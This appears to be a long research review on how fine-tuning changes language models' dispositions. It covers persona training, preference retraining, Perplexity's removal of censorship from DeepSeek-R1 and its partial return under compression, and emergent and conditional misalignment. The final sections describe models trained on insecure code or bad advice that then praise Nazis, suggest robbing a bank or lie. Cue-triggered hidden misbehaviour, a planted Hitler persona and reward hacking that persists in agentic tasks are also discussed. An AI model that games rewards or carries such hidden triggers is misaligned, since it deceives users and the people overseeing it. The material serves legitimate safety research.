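Introspection clearly helped, though perhaps not because the texts were about the model itself. It also increased the training text from about 6 million tokens to 14 million. The teacher's examples had one question and one answer each, while the conversations between copies lasted ten turns, so the fully trained models had more practice at staying in character over a conversation. Maiya and colleagues suggest varying the amount, diversity and source of the introspective texts to find out what causes the improvement.

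### Manner and judgment

A persona can pass all these tests without changing the model's decisions. When someone asked the original Llama where to buy steroids, it answered "I can't help with that." The sarcastic version joked that the user must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger and recommended legal supplements. The caring version gently suggested healthier approaches, and the poetic one talked about rivers carving stone. Maiya and colleagues count all four answers as refusals and present the example as evidence that character training changes manner more than content.

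Most of the 144 traits also describe manner. The list includes "ethical", "conservative" and "progressive", but a preference for the word "ethical" is weak evidence of what a model would do when honesty conflicts with kindness. A test of values needs cases in which different values lead to different decisions.

The misaligned persona comes closer to such a test. Its constitution favours advice that seems helpful but misleads, and the trained models also did worse on standard multiple-choice tests. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 67.4% to 53.9%, while the loving version scored 65.3%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, all three misaligned models lost between 8 and 19 percentage points. These questions don't concern the assistant's personality, so the character affected answers well beyond their tone. However, the teacher's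 examples included many subtly wrong answers to factual questions, so the students may simply have learned to give wrong answers. Qwen's MMLU score also fell only slightly, from 74.1% to 73.5%.

All three models have fewer than 10 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), and commercial assistants are usually much larger. Larger models might take on a character more thoroughly, or might be better at playing one from a prompt. Even among these three, prompting sometimes came close to training on coherence. A model acting as judge rated the trained version of Llama more coherent than the prompted one in 89% of comparisons, but the trained version of Gemma in only 56.5%.

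### Retraining preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied preferences between outcomes, which are closer to values than conversational style is. They described two outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked the model which it would prefer. They asked each question with the options in both orders, because models can favour whichever option comes first. The main experiments covered 500 outcomes and 23 models.

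A utility model summarises these choices by giving each outcome o an average value μ(o) and a spread σ(o), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is then:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution, so a difference of 0 gives 50%. A model's preferences are coherent if one set of values predicts most of its choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x.

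The utility model also defines precisely what it means to change a preference. In an invented example, a model chooses between a larger housing budget (μ = 1.2, σ = 0.6) and a tax cut (μ = 0.4, σ = 0.8). The denominator is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the model chooses housing with probability Φ(0.8), or 79%. Further training on this choice lowers that to 42%. If the training did this by reducing μ for the housing budget to 0.2, every other choice that involves the housing budget should change too. Against a new railway with μ = 0.7 and σ = 0.8, the probability of choosing housing should fall from 69% to 31%, although the training never mentioned railways. If it stays near 69%, the model has only learned a new answer to the question about housing and the tax cut.

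Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. They report that this reduced the model's political biases, including in scenarios outside the training distribution, as would be expected if its underlying utilities had changed but not if it had only memorised answers. The new preferences are the assembly's rather than neutral ones, so the result depends on who the simulated members are and how faithfully the simulation represents them.

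Choices between described outcomes are still stated preferences, and a model may consistently pick one option without the preference affecting anything else it does. *Do LLMs Have Desires*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a way to test for such effects. The method needs tasks on which a model improves when told to give its best effort. Standard tests of reasoning, mathematics and coding showed no improvement, but some writing tasks did, including grant abstracts and persuasive essays. A tester can use tasks like these to see whether a model writes better when offered an outcome it prefers. If retraining towards the assembly had changed the model's values in a fuller sense, it should also have changed which outcomes work as incentives.

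### Training choices and testing language

In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) trained models only on choices and then looked for changes in their language. Each training example described an everyday situation, such as a friend cancelling plans, and listed four numbered responses, two of them healthy and two typical of a mental disorder. The model had to reply with a single number. One version learned to choose responses typical of depression, another those typical of paranoia, and a baseline the healthy ones.

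Although the training answers contained no words, training changed which words the models were likely to produce. After "I feel", the healthy version's most probable next word was "grateful", at 40%, while the depressed version's was "tired", at 8%, followed by "sad". Responses to clinical questionnaires changed too. The paranoid version of Llama gave threatening interpretations an average probability of 89%, compared with 18% for the healthy version. As with the self-beliefs that Wu and colleagues trained, training on a narrow set of examples affected kinds of response that were not in the set.

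The study has weaker evidence that training produced something specific to each disorder. A control version of Qwen was trained to choose negative responses that weren't tied to any particular disorder. It gave depressive answers a probability of 0.82, almost as high as the depressed version's 0.88, so a general negative tendency could account for nearly all of that score. The two versions differed on paranoia, where the control scored 0.66 and the depressed version 0.26.

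The training also affected text unrelated to mood. Milano and Marocco compared the next-word predictions of the depressed and healthy versions using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. For Llama, the divergence was 0.88 on psychological openings and 0.50 on factual ones such as "The capital of France is". Each test used only ten prompts, and the margins of error for these two figures overlap slightly. The researchers point out that the clinical questionnaires have not been validated for language models. They also took no measurements inside the models.

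Milano and Marocco also conclude that training goes deeper than prompting, but their evidence is anecdotal, and they give no figures for the comparison. When they told the original Qwen to act paranoid, it added disclaimers about being an AI and advice to seek professional help, while the fine-tuned models added neither. A better prompt might have removed the disclaimers, which is why Slocum and colleagues compared training with a strong prompt.

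### Selecting a character or creating one

If a few million tokens of training can make a model loving or malicious, the training may be drawing on characters the model could already simulate. This is the central claim of the persona selection model. According to Marks and colleagues, a language model learns to simulate many characters as it learns to predict text, because predicting what people write requires modeling the people who write it. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which is the one users mostly interact with.

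The simplest version of the idea treats a model's answer as a weighted mixture of what its characters would write:

p(y | x) = Σ π(c) × p(y | c, x)

Here c stands for a character and π(c) for the weight the model gives it. Training on a response y raises the weight of each character in proportion to how likely that character was to write it:

π′(c) ∝ π(c) × p(y | c, x)

Suppose a model starts with a weight of 90% on a helpful assistant and 10% on a sarcastic one, and the sarcastic character is ten times as likely to write a particular training response. Training on one such response changes the ratio of the weights to 0.9 to 1, which gives the sarcastic character 53%. A second response raises that to 92%. A system prompt can shift the weights in the same way, but only for one conversation.

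On this account, training changes the model's default character but not the range of characters it can produce. That would explain why prompted personas collapsed when Maiya and colleagues told models to be natural. The instruction returned the models to their default character, which was the new persona only in the trained models. A new default can still be a change in the model's dispositions, even if training created nothing new. But the old character would still be available, and a suitable prompt or a little more training might bring it back.

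Marks and colleagues' best evidence comes from activations. Lu and colleagues found a direction that represents a model's identity as an AI assistant. Before assistant training, the same direction represented helpful, professional human characters. Both prompts and training also shift activations along persona vectors, the directions associated with traits such as flattery. These findings show that training reuses existing representations, but not that it adds nothing else. Marks and colleagues warn that reused representations may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias the evidence in favour of their account.

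Some evidence counts against the strictest version. Other researchers have found features that exist only after assistant training, although in one study they made up less than 1% of the total. Marks and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a user says that a coin flip will decide whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 solves a harmless problem about dice or writes a plan to poison a city's water supply. The model completes the user's message, including the result of the flip, so it is not writing as the Assistant. It gave the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other result 1%. Across 50 variants it consistently favoured the Assistant's preferred task, while the same model before assistant training gave each result a probability of about 50%.

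If training had only selected a character for the Assistant's turns, the Assistant's preferences should not affect a coin flip that someone else reports. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may have leaked into the other characters. The preferences might instead belong to the underlying model and influence whatever it writes. Testing many kinds of text with no assistant in them could help distinguish these explanations, particularly if the preferences persisted in characters who should have opposite ones.

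The selection account also implies that a good enough prompt could make the original model voice any character that training can produce. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, tried to shift two small models on ten values from a standard psychological theory, using prompts, step-by-step reasoning and two kinds of fine-tuning. By their criteria, a prompt was enough in 13 of the 20 cases. Both models needed training to shift on the value of power. Qwen 2.5 7B shifted by 0.33 with a prompt and by 0.84 with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. Training may have produced something new, or the researchers may just not have found the best prompt.

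The opposite test, prompting a fine-tuned model to bring back its old character, would be more decisive. If training only changes how much weight the model gives each character, a long enough prompt full of examples in the old character's voice should bring it back. If the model could not produce its old judgments with any amount of such material, it would have lost something it should still have under the simple version. The eight short instructions in Maiya and colleagues' experiment are too weak for this test.

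The broader account may be difficult to refute. Models sometimes make mistakes that no human character would make, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and near-nonsense strings can make them comply with requests they normally refuse. Marks and colleagues attribute both to the model's failure to simulate the Assistant well. Each explanation is plausible, but an account that attributes every unhuman behaviour to poor simulation makes few firm predictions. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the account is, and expect that much larger amounts of later training could make it less accurate.

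They also describe how a model could change characters from one topic to another. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a well-informed character who lies, or it could switch, for that topic only, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. Either way, its answers about the Olympics would be the same. A model trained to be even-handed about one political party might likewise switch to a bland character whenever the party is named, and keep its old leaning on every question that doesn't name it.

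## R1 1776: removing Chinese state censorship from DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 with open weights in January 2025. On most subjects, the model wrote out a long chain of reasoning before it answered, but on many questions about Chinese politics it skipped the reasoning and either refused to answer or stated the Chinese government's position.

Perplexity, an American AI search company, tried to train this behaviour out. It released a further-trained version called R1 1776 on 18 February 2025, in an announcement that TestingCatalog reproduces. The model card, Perplexity's *R1 1776*, claims that the training removed Chinese Communist Party censorship and left the model's reasoning ability intact. One of the company's examples was a question about how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. According to eWeek, the original model restated China's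 claim to Taiwan and made no financial prediction, while R1 1776 discussed possible Chinese retaliation such as export bans and tariffs.

### What the original model did

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, looked for questions that R1 censors and other models answer. They started with 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet but were archived by the news organisation China Digital Times. They drew up 96 categories of sensitive topic from these articles, then collected questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They discarded any question that at least one of three other models flagged as harmful, because an existing set of prompts about the Party contained many that an OpenAI model also refused. Finally, they kept only the questions that R1 censored, which left 10,030 in English.

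R1 censored all of these by construction. In 97.3% of cases it gave a stock answer favourable to China, and in the other 2.7% it refused outright. When the researchers asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, R1 replied that Taiwan had always belonged to China. To estimate how often R1 censors a topic, they wrote 30 new questions for each category. R1 censored all 30 in 66 of the 96 categories. But they found no censorship when they asked R1 to summarise or translate texts on the same subjects, so the behaviour depended on the kind of request as well as the topic.

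In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each of 646 topics from the same archive. Twelve requests (1.9%) produced an error message or a blank reply. In another 72 (about 11%), the topic's key words appeared in the reasoning but not in the reply. Neither happened with 20 topics unrelated to China. The researchers also gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model behind R1, and compared V3's answers with R1's. Words such as "transparency" and "objective" often appeared only in V3's answers. This evidence of suppression is less direct than a refusal, because a reply can address a topic without repeating its key words, and some of the differences between V3's and R1's answers may reflect how the two models write.

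The two audits seem to disagree. Naseh and colleagues found near-total censorship in most categories, while Qiu and colleagues found it in about one request in eight. The results probably differ because the audits counted different things. A stock answer about Taiwan mentions Taiwan, so Qiu and colleagues would not have counted it as suppression. The prompts also differed, and a request to comment on a social issue may be less likely to trigger a stock answer than a pointed question is. Qiu and colleagues suggest instead that Naseh and colleagues tested smaller versions of R1 with stricter moderation, but the high rates came from the full R1, and Naseh and colleagues found that the smaller versions censored at most 0.3% of the prompts.

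Qiu and colleagues used DeepSeek's own online service, where four of their requests returned the error message "Content Exists Risk". The message probably came from a separate filter that isn't included with the downloadable weights. Perplexity had to deal with the censorship in the weights themselves.

### Perplexity's training and its test

Human experts identified about 300 topics that the Party censors. Perplexity then built a classifier to recognise these topics in several languages and used it to find questions about them from its users. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* quotes the company as saying that it used only questions that users had agreed to let it train on, and that it filtered out those containing personal information. Perplexity paired the resulting 40,000 prompts with factual answers that included reasoning in R1's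 usual style, and fine-tuned R1 on the pairs. As The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* points out, the company did not disclose where the answers came from, so outsiders cannot check their accuracy or slant.

For the test, Perplexity assembled more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged whether each reply was evasive or overly sanitised. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the original R1 censored about 85% of the sensitive questions and R1 1776 censored none. On the same test, DeepSeek-V3 censored about 73%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 5%, o3-mini 1% and GPT-4o none.

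Perplexity also released a smaller version with 70 billion parameters, built on Meta's Llama. Its model card, *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, reports a censorship score of 0.2, compared with 80.53 for DeepSeek's equivalent. Scores on standard tests hardly changed. MMLU, for instance, went from 88.52 to 88.40.

A result of zero in 1,000 is strong evidence about questions of the same kind. If a model censored a share p of such questions, the probability of seeing no censorship in 1,000 independent ones would be

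(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

This probability falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.3%, so the true rate on questions drawn in the same way is probably lower than that. The calculation doesn't apply to questions drawn in another way or to a different copy of the model. Perplexity both trained and tested on commonly censored topics, so its result is only the denominator of a retention ratio.

Naseh and colleagues provide some evidence that the censorship was removed broadly, because they chose their 96 categories independently. They sent all 10,030 prompts to R1 1776 through Perplexity's online service and found no refusals or stock answers, which were the most common form of censorship in the original model. They tested only in English.

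The test of evasiveness also did not measure whether the new answers were true, so a model could score perfectly by confidently giving wrong ones. Naseh and colleagues found a way to get full answers from the original R1 to 97.86% of the prompts without changing its weights, so the model still had most of the knowledge it had been withholding. They then compared these answers with R1 1776's on 600 prompts. GPT-4.1 judged the original's answer more accurate in 58% of cases, and o3 did so in 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of the manifesto Charter 08. According to GPT-4.1, he was neither. The judges, both language models, had to choose one answer each time, so these figures are not error rates.

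### An open-ended audit and a compressed copy

A test set can only contain topics that its designers thought of. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) developed an audit that gets a model to suggest topics it might refuse, uses those suggestions to find more, and then checks each topic separately with ordinary requests. They first tried it on Tulu 3 8B, whose refusal training data is public. The audit found about 83% of the 36 topics in that data, compared with 77% for simply asking the model what it refuses. On DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model, however, direct questions failed to reveal the topics sensitive to the Party, while the audit found many, including human rights, Taiwan and the Chinese political system.

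The researchers then audited two copies of the 70-billion-parameter R1 1776. One stored each weight in 16 bits, as Perplexity had released it. The other was quantized, or compressed by storing each weight less precisely, in 8 bits. Companies quantize models to make them cheaper to run. The compressed copy refused to discuss ten clusters of topics, in line with Party positions, while the uncompressed copy refused none. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the compressed copy skipped its reasoning and replied, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." The uncompressed copy described the protests and the crackdown.

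The paper's introduction reports that the audit found many Party-aligned refusals in R1 1776, without mentioning compression. Its abstract describes the model as robust to censorship and limits the refusals to the compressed copy, which agrees with the detailed results. On this evidence, Perplexity's training worked on the weights it released, at least for refusals. Rager and colleagues looked mainly for refusals, so their audit could have missed stock answers, which made up nearly all the censorship that Naseh and colleagues found in the full-sized R1.

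The researchers also saw similar refusals from Perplexity's own online service. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the service was running a compressed version of the model, whereas the company had evaluated an uncompressed one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025, seven weeks after the release. Until then, some customers may have been using a model that still refused questions Perplexity had advertised it as answering. Naseh and colleagues may have got a perfect result from the same service because they tested it after the fix or used the full-sized model.

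It is also unclear how much the 70-billion-parameter model censored before Perplexity modified it. Perplexity gave DeepSeek's version a score of 80.53 on its censorship test, but Naseh and colleagues found that the model censored its answers to only 0.15% of their prompts. Language may explain much of the gap. Naseh and colleagues' prompts were all in English, Perplexity's test was multilingual, and most of the forbidden topics that Rager and colleagues list for this model are in Chinese. Perplexity's broader definition of censorship, which included sanitised answers, may account for some of the rest.

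### Why compression might bring refusals back

The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly and that compression rounded the changes away. A basic form of 8-bit compression replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ)

Suppose Δ is 0.005 and fine-tuning raised a weight from 0.201 to 0.202. Both values round to 0.200, so the compressed weight is the same as it would be without fine-tuning.

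But rounding can also magnify a change. If fine-tuning raised another weight from 0.202 to 0.203, the first value would round to 0.200 and the second to 0.205, so a change of 0.001 would become 0.005. When weights are spread evenly between the steps, a change of 0.001 disappears in four cases out of five and becomes five times as large in the fifth, so the average change is still 0.001. Rounding returns most of the weights to their old compressed values and adds noise, but it doesn't cancel the fine-tuning overall. For the old refusals to return, the new behaviour must have been unusually sensitive to that noise.

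Such sensitivity is plausible. In studies of toxic language, Lee and colleagues and Yang and colleagues found that training left the old mechanism almost intact and suppressed its effects through many small shifts. Censorship also seems to take very little training to install. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples, and a small Qwen model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. If a few examples can make a model censor, a small disturbance might make a retrained model censor again. The number of examples is only a rough guide to the size of the change, though, because a few examples can change the weights a lot.

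The evidence is mostly against a second explanation, that compression damaged the model in a general way and that damaged models produce refusals. Rager and colleagues also list a compressed copy of Llama 3.3 70B among the models they audited, and Llama refused none of the topics sensitive to the Party. The wording of the refusals is further evidence, since the compressed R1 1776 declined to discuss Tiananmen in the same words as the original R1. Losing the reasoning step doesn't seem to be enough to cause refusals either. When the researchers made DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three. General damage may have weakened the new behaviour, but the content of the refusals almost certainly came from DeepSeek's training.

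The audit could have produced the refusals, because it steers the model's reasoning toward forbidden topics. Rager and colleagues guarded against this by confirming each refusal in a separate step, and the same procedure found nothing comparable in the uncompressed copy. The method may still have affected which topics turned up, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between the copies.

I think the most likely explanation is that Perplexity's training suppressed DeepSeek's censorship without removing its basis, and that compression weakened the suppression. To test whether rounding in particular matters, one could add random noise to the uncompressed weights, matched in size to the rounding errors. If the refusals returned as often, that would suggest the suppression is fragile to small weight changes in general. It would also help to compress a Llama model that had learned Perplexity's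 answers but never DeepSeek's refusals. If the compressed model answered freely, that would be evidence that the refusals come from what remains of DeepSeek's censorship.

The work on compression by Egashira and colleagues, which Rager and colleagues cite, is of limited help because it concerns a deliberate attack that exploits compression. A model designed to change when compressed is poor evidence that compression will accidentally reverse ordinary fine-tuning. The R1 1776 result also rests on one model and one level of compression, and ten clusters of topics do not give a refusal rate. It does show that a change can fail to persist even without further training, which matters for defining a disposition change. Rounding the same weights is a very mild intervention, so a new disposition that disappears under it was not deeply established.

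### The same questions in Chinese

A few weeks after the release, the independent developer xlr8harder reported that R1 1776 refused many requests in Chinese. BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* reports that he suspected a "generalization failure", in which training had changed the model's behaviour less in Chinese because so much Chinese text is censored. He had used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to translate the requests and could not verify the translations.

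The refusals could reflect a serious gap in a model that Perplexity had trained and tested in several languages, or they could have come from compression, since Perplexity's service may still have been running the compressed version at the time. Rager and colleagues found that the compressed and uncompressed copies of the smaller model differed sharply in both English and Chinese, which suggests that the uncompressed copy answered in Chinese too.

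Censorship in the original R1 also varied with language. Naseh and colleagues translated English prompts that R1 had already censored, and R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. Choosing prompts this way biases the comparison towards lower rates in languages other than English, but the difference between Chinese and Farsi is still large.

Some of the difference between languages may not come from DeepSeek. Fortune (2026) reports research in which GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. It also reports a study in *Nature* that found Chinese state media in AI training data. A fine-tune that removed everything DeepSeek had added might therefore still leave a slant in the model's Chinese answers. To separate the possible causes, a tester could put the same questions to the compressed and uncompressed copies in English,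 Chinese and a third language. China Media Project (2025) describes a later comparison of Chinese models by SpeechMap.ai that used Finnish as its third language.

### Fixed test sets and outside checks

Perplexity's test measured the outputs of one copy of the model on a particular set of questions. Rerunning it on the compressed copy the company was serving would have caught that copy's refusals, since Tiananmen is a well-known topic. Part of the failure was therefore that Perplexity tested the wrong copy, and finding the refusals did not require an open-ended search. Such a search would matter more if the remaining refusals concerned topics missing from the original 300 questions.

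An open-ended audit is also limited, because it depends on what the model can be led to suggest and because a count of refusals leaves out false or slanted answers. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, frequently give false answers about subjects such as Falun Gong and the Tiananmen protests. A model that lied about every sensitive topic would pass an audit that looked only for refusals. A fixed set of questions with agreed facts would catch the lies better and let testers compare answers to the same questions before and after each change to the model.

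Because Perplexity had published the weights, Rager and colleagues could run both copies and trace the difference to compression. They could have seen the refusals through the online service alone, but would have had to rely on the company to explain them. Their method also requires control over how a model's reply begins, which most closed services do not offer. However, open weights also lead to more versions that need checking. Hugging Face, the website that hosts the models, lists 18 compressed versions of the 70-billion-parameter R1 1776 and 12 of the full-sized one, and Perplexity's published scores do not show how any of them behaves.

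## Harmful fine-tuning and incomplete repair

Perplexity wanted to change how a model answered questions on about 300 topics, and it was unclear whether the change would last. Fine-tuning can also change much more than its designers wanted. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks in which the assistant always supplied code with security flaws and never mentioned them. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in other, often worse ways.

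The training set contained 6,000 requests for Python code, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). Betley and colleagues also trained two kinds of control model. One learned from secure code written for the same requests, and the other learned from the same insecure code, but with users asking for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned, so insecure code alone did not seem to be enough to cause the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the effect depends on what the code implies about the assistant. Someone who slips flaws into a stranger's program without saying so probably means harm, unlike someone who writes them for a class.

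The usual test for emergent misalignment has eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly or what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time. When the researchers changed the prompts to suggest a programming context, the rate rose to 65%.

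Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, reproduced the effect and extended it to wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on wrong advice in any of these fields, but not after training on correct advice. One version, trained only on bad car advice, suggested that a user who needed money rob a bank. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was about as susceptible, so the effect is not just a loss of training to refuse harmful requests.

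Nobody asked for this disposition change, and it easily passes the test of breadth. A company that fine-tunes a model to change one value also cannot assume the others will stay the same. However, Dubiński and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that broad and narrow misalignment have distinct representations in a model's activations, and that fine-tuning produces broad misalignment by default. A trainer might therefore be able to change one value alone, but would have to take steps to do so.

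The exact rates mean little outside the study that measured them. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the rates depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the cut-off scores. They built a larger test, with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, and applied it to eight models and thirteen harmful datasets. Control models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no effect, which supports the basic finding. But models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in different ways, so similar rates don't show that two models acquired the same values.

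### Diluting the bad data

Dubiński and colleagues tested three remedies: diluting the bad training data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and presenting the bad behaviour during training as something requested. On the eight standard questions, all three made models look aligned or much closer to it. But misaligned answers returned when a prompt shared some feature with the bad training examples. The researchers call this conditional misalignment.

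The first dilution experiment used recipes in which fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and all other dishes were safe. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the questions mentioned fishing or the sea, the rates of misaligned answers on three of them were 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7%. But GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers to questions unrelated to the sea, even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

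The effect was much larger when the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The cue in this case was a system prompt that asked for answers in a code-like format and did not mention security or harm.

| Training | Model | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only (Betley and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 20% | 65% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | GPT-4o | At most 0.4% | 22.3% |
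| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | GPT-4.1 | At most 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | GPT-4o | 0.1% or less | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0 | 7.1% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4o | Near 0 | 0.3% |

The share of insecure code in the mixture made little difference to GPT-4o. With the cue, the model misbehaved 25.0% of the time when the mixture was 90% insecure code, compared with 22.3% when it was 20%. Without the cue, the rate at 90% was still no more than 0.4%, so a small proportion of good conversations was enough to keep nearly all the misbehaviour from appearing in the standard test. On some questions, the rate with the cue fell as the share of insecure code rose. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same general pattern with insecure code and with bad advice about security.

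These results show that the retention ratio can understate how far a change has spread. If the cued questions count as the context closest to the training, the ratio is 20/65, or about 0.31, for the model trained only on insecure code. After dilution it is at most 0.4/22.3, or about 0.02. A ratio that low would normally suggest that the training had changed little beyond its target, but the cued questions are about money, marriage and ruling the world, and resemble programming only in their format. The change spread to new subjects but hardly at all to new formats, so a tester who varies only one of these can badly misjudge how far the change spread.

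### Training on good data afterwards

A developer who discovers emergent misalignment can also try to train it away. Wang and colleagues reported that this was easy. Fewer than 150 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment rate of their GPT-4o model to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. They suggest that good data from another field may mainly suppress the spread of the bad behaviour, while good data from the same field does more to reverse the original training.

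Some quick recoveries may also be artefacts. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples, and then stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the model could become misaligned a second time. Their model and data differed from OpenAI's, so the experiment does not refute that result, but it shows that a change in style can be mistaken for a change in values.

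Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned models on up to 10,000 good conversations. This repaired GPT-4o almost completely. With the cue, about ten of its 2,400 answers (0.41%) were still misaligned, compared with about one without it. The 2,400 answers consisted of 100 to each of eight questions from each of three training runs. The paper describes the remaining misalignment as substantial on two of the questions, but even if all ten misaligned answers came from those two, they would be less than 2% of the answers to them. The repair was less thorough in other models. GPT-4.1 still responded to the cue after 10,000 good conversations, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so after about 43,000.

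A simple calculation suggests why this worked so much better than dilution. Suppose 20% of the training examples are bad, and a model behaves badly with the same probability r in every context. Its average loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

loss(r) = −0.2 ln r − 0.8 ln(1 − r)

The loss is lowest at r = 0.2, where it is about 0.50. A model that behaves badly only around code can bring the loss close to 0. Training on the mixture therefore favours a model that learns when to misbehave. Training on good data alone doesn't favour misbehaviour in any context, and any that remains is likely to be in contexts that the good examples don't cover.

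The calculation is much simplified, but it agrees with Dubiński and colleagues' explanation. They think fine-tuning on bad data produces both a general tendency and tendencies tied to particular contexts, and that the remedies mainly reduce the general one.

### Presenting the bad behaviour as requested

The third remedy developed out of Betley and colleagues' control model, which was trained on conversations where users asked for insecure code for a good reason and had passed the original test. Dubiński and colleagues trained new copies and asked them the standard questions in a classroom framing like the one in the training data. The GPT-4.1 copies gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while copies trained on secure code stayed near zero. In GPT-4o the effect was barely detectable. The control training was therefore not as harmless as the original test had suggested, at least for one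 of the two models.

Inoculation prompting, which Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the same idea more systematically. This remedy worked for Jose and Stastny where their synthetic documents failed. The developer trains the model with a prompt that asks for the bad behaviour or explains it, and removes the prompt afterwards. The prompt makes the behaviour unsurprising, so the model should need to change less in general to produce it.

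Dubiński and colleagues trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that described the assistant as malicious. Harmless prompts, including one that told the model to seek the truth, later brought back misaligned answers. The same harmless prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on copies trained on secure code. Restoring the malicious prompt also brought back misaligned answers, but this proves little because that prompt calls for malice.

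A second experiment used 90 distinctively formatted answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as his favourite composer, among 3,000 ordinary examples. When the researchers asked for that format, models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. Training with an inoculation prompt about role-play largely suppressed this in nine of ten runs. Putting the prompt back raised the rate to nearly 100%, far above the rate without inoculation, and a prompt with the opposite meaning also revived the persona in some copies. With a different inoculation prompt, only prompts close to it in wording or meaning revived the persona. Nobody can yet reliably predict which cues will revive it.

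Tying the behaviour to an invented word, which should have few other associations, does not seem to solve the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that every cue the researchers tried still increased misalignment. Negating the instruction or replacing the invented word with English synonyms often triggered the behaviour too, although the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

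### Aligned in chat but not in agentic tasks

The experiments on insecure code used artificial data and somewhat odd cues. A 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, summarised by Dubiński and colleagues, came closer to commercial training by using reinforcement learning on programming environments from Anthropic's own production training. Models that learned to reward hack in these environments became misaligned more widely. The researchers then gave these models safety training on prompts that resembled ordinary chat. The misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but as much as 70% of it remained on some agentic evaluations, where a model carries out a task through a series of actions. MacDiarmid and colleagues call this context-dependent misalignment.

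This result matters more in practice than a cue about fish, because agentic work is a major use of these products. It is also easier to anticipate, since a company that had trained a model for safety only in chat would know it had left out agentic tasks, but might never guess that a particular answer format was a cue.

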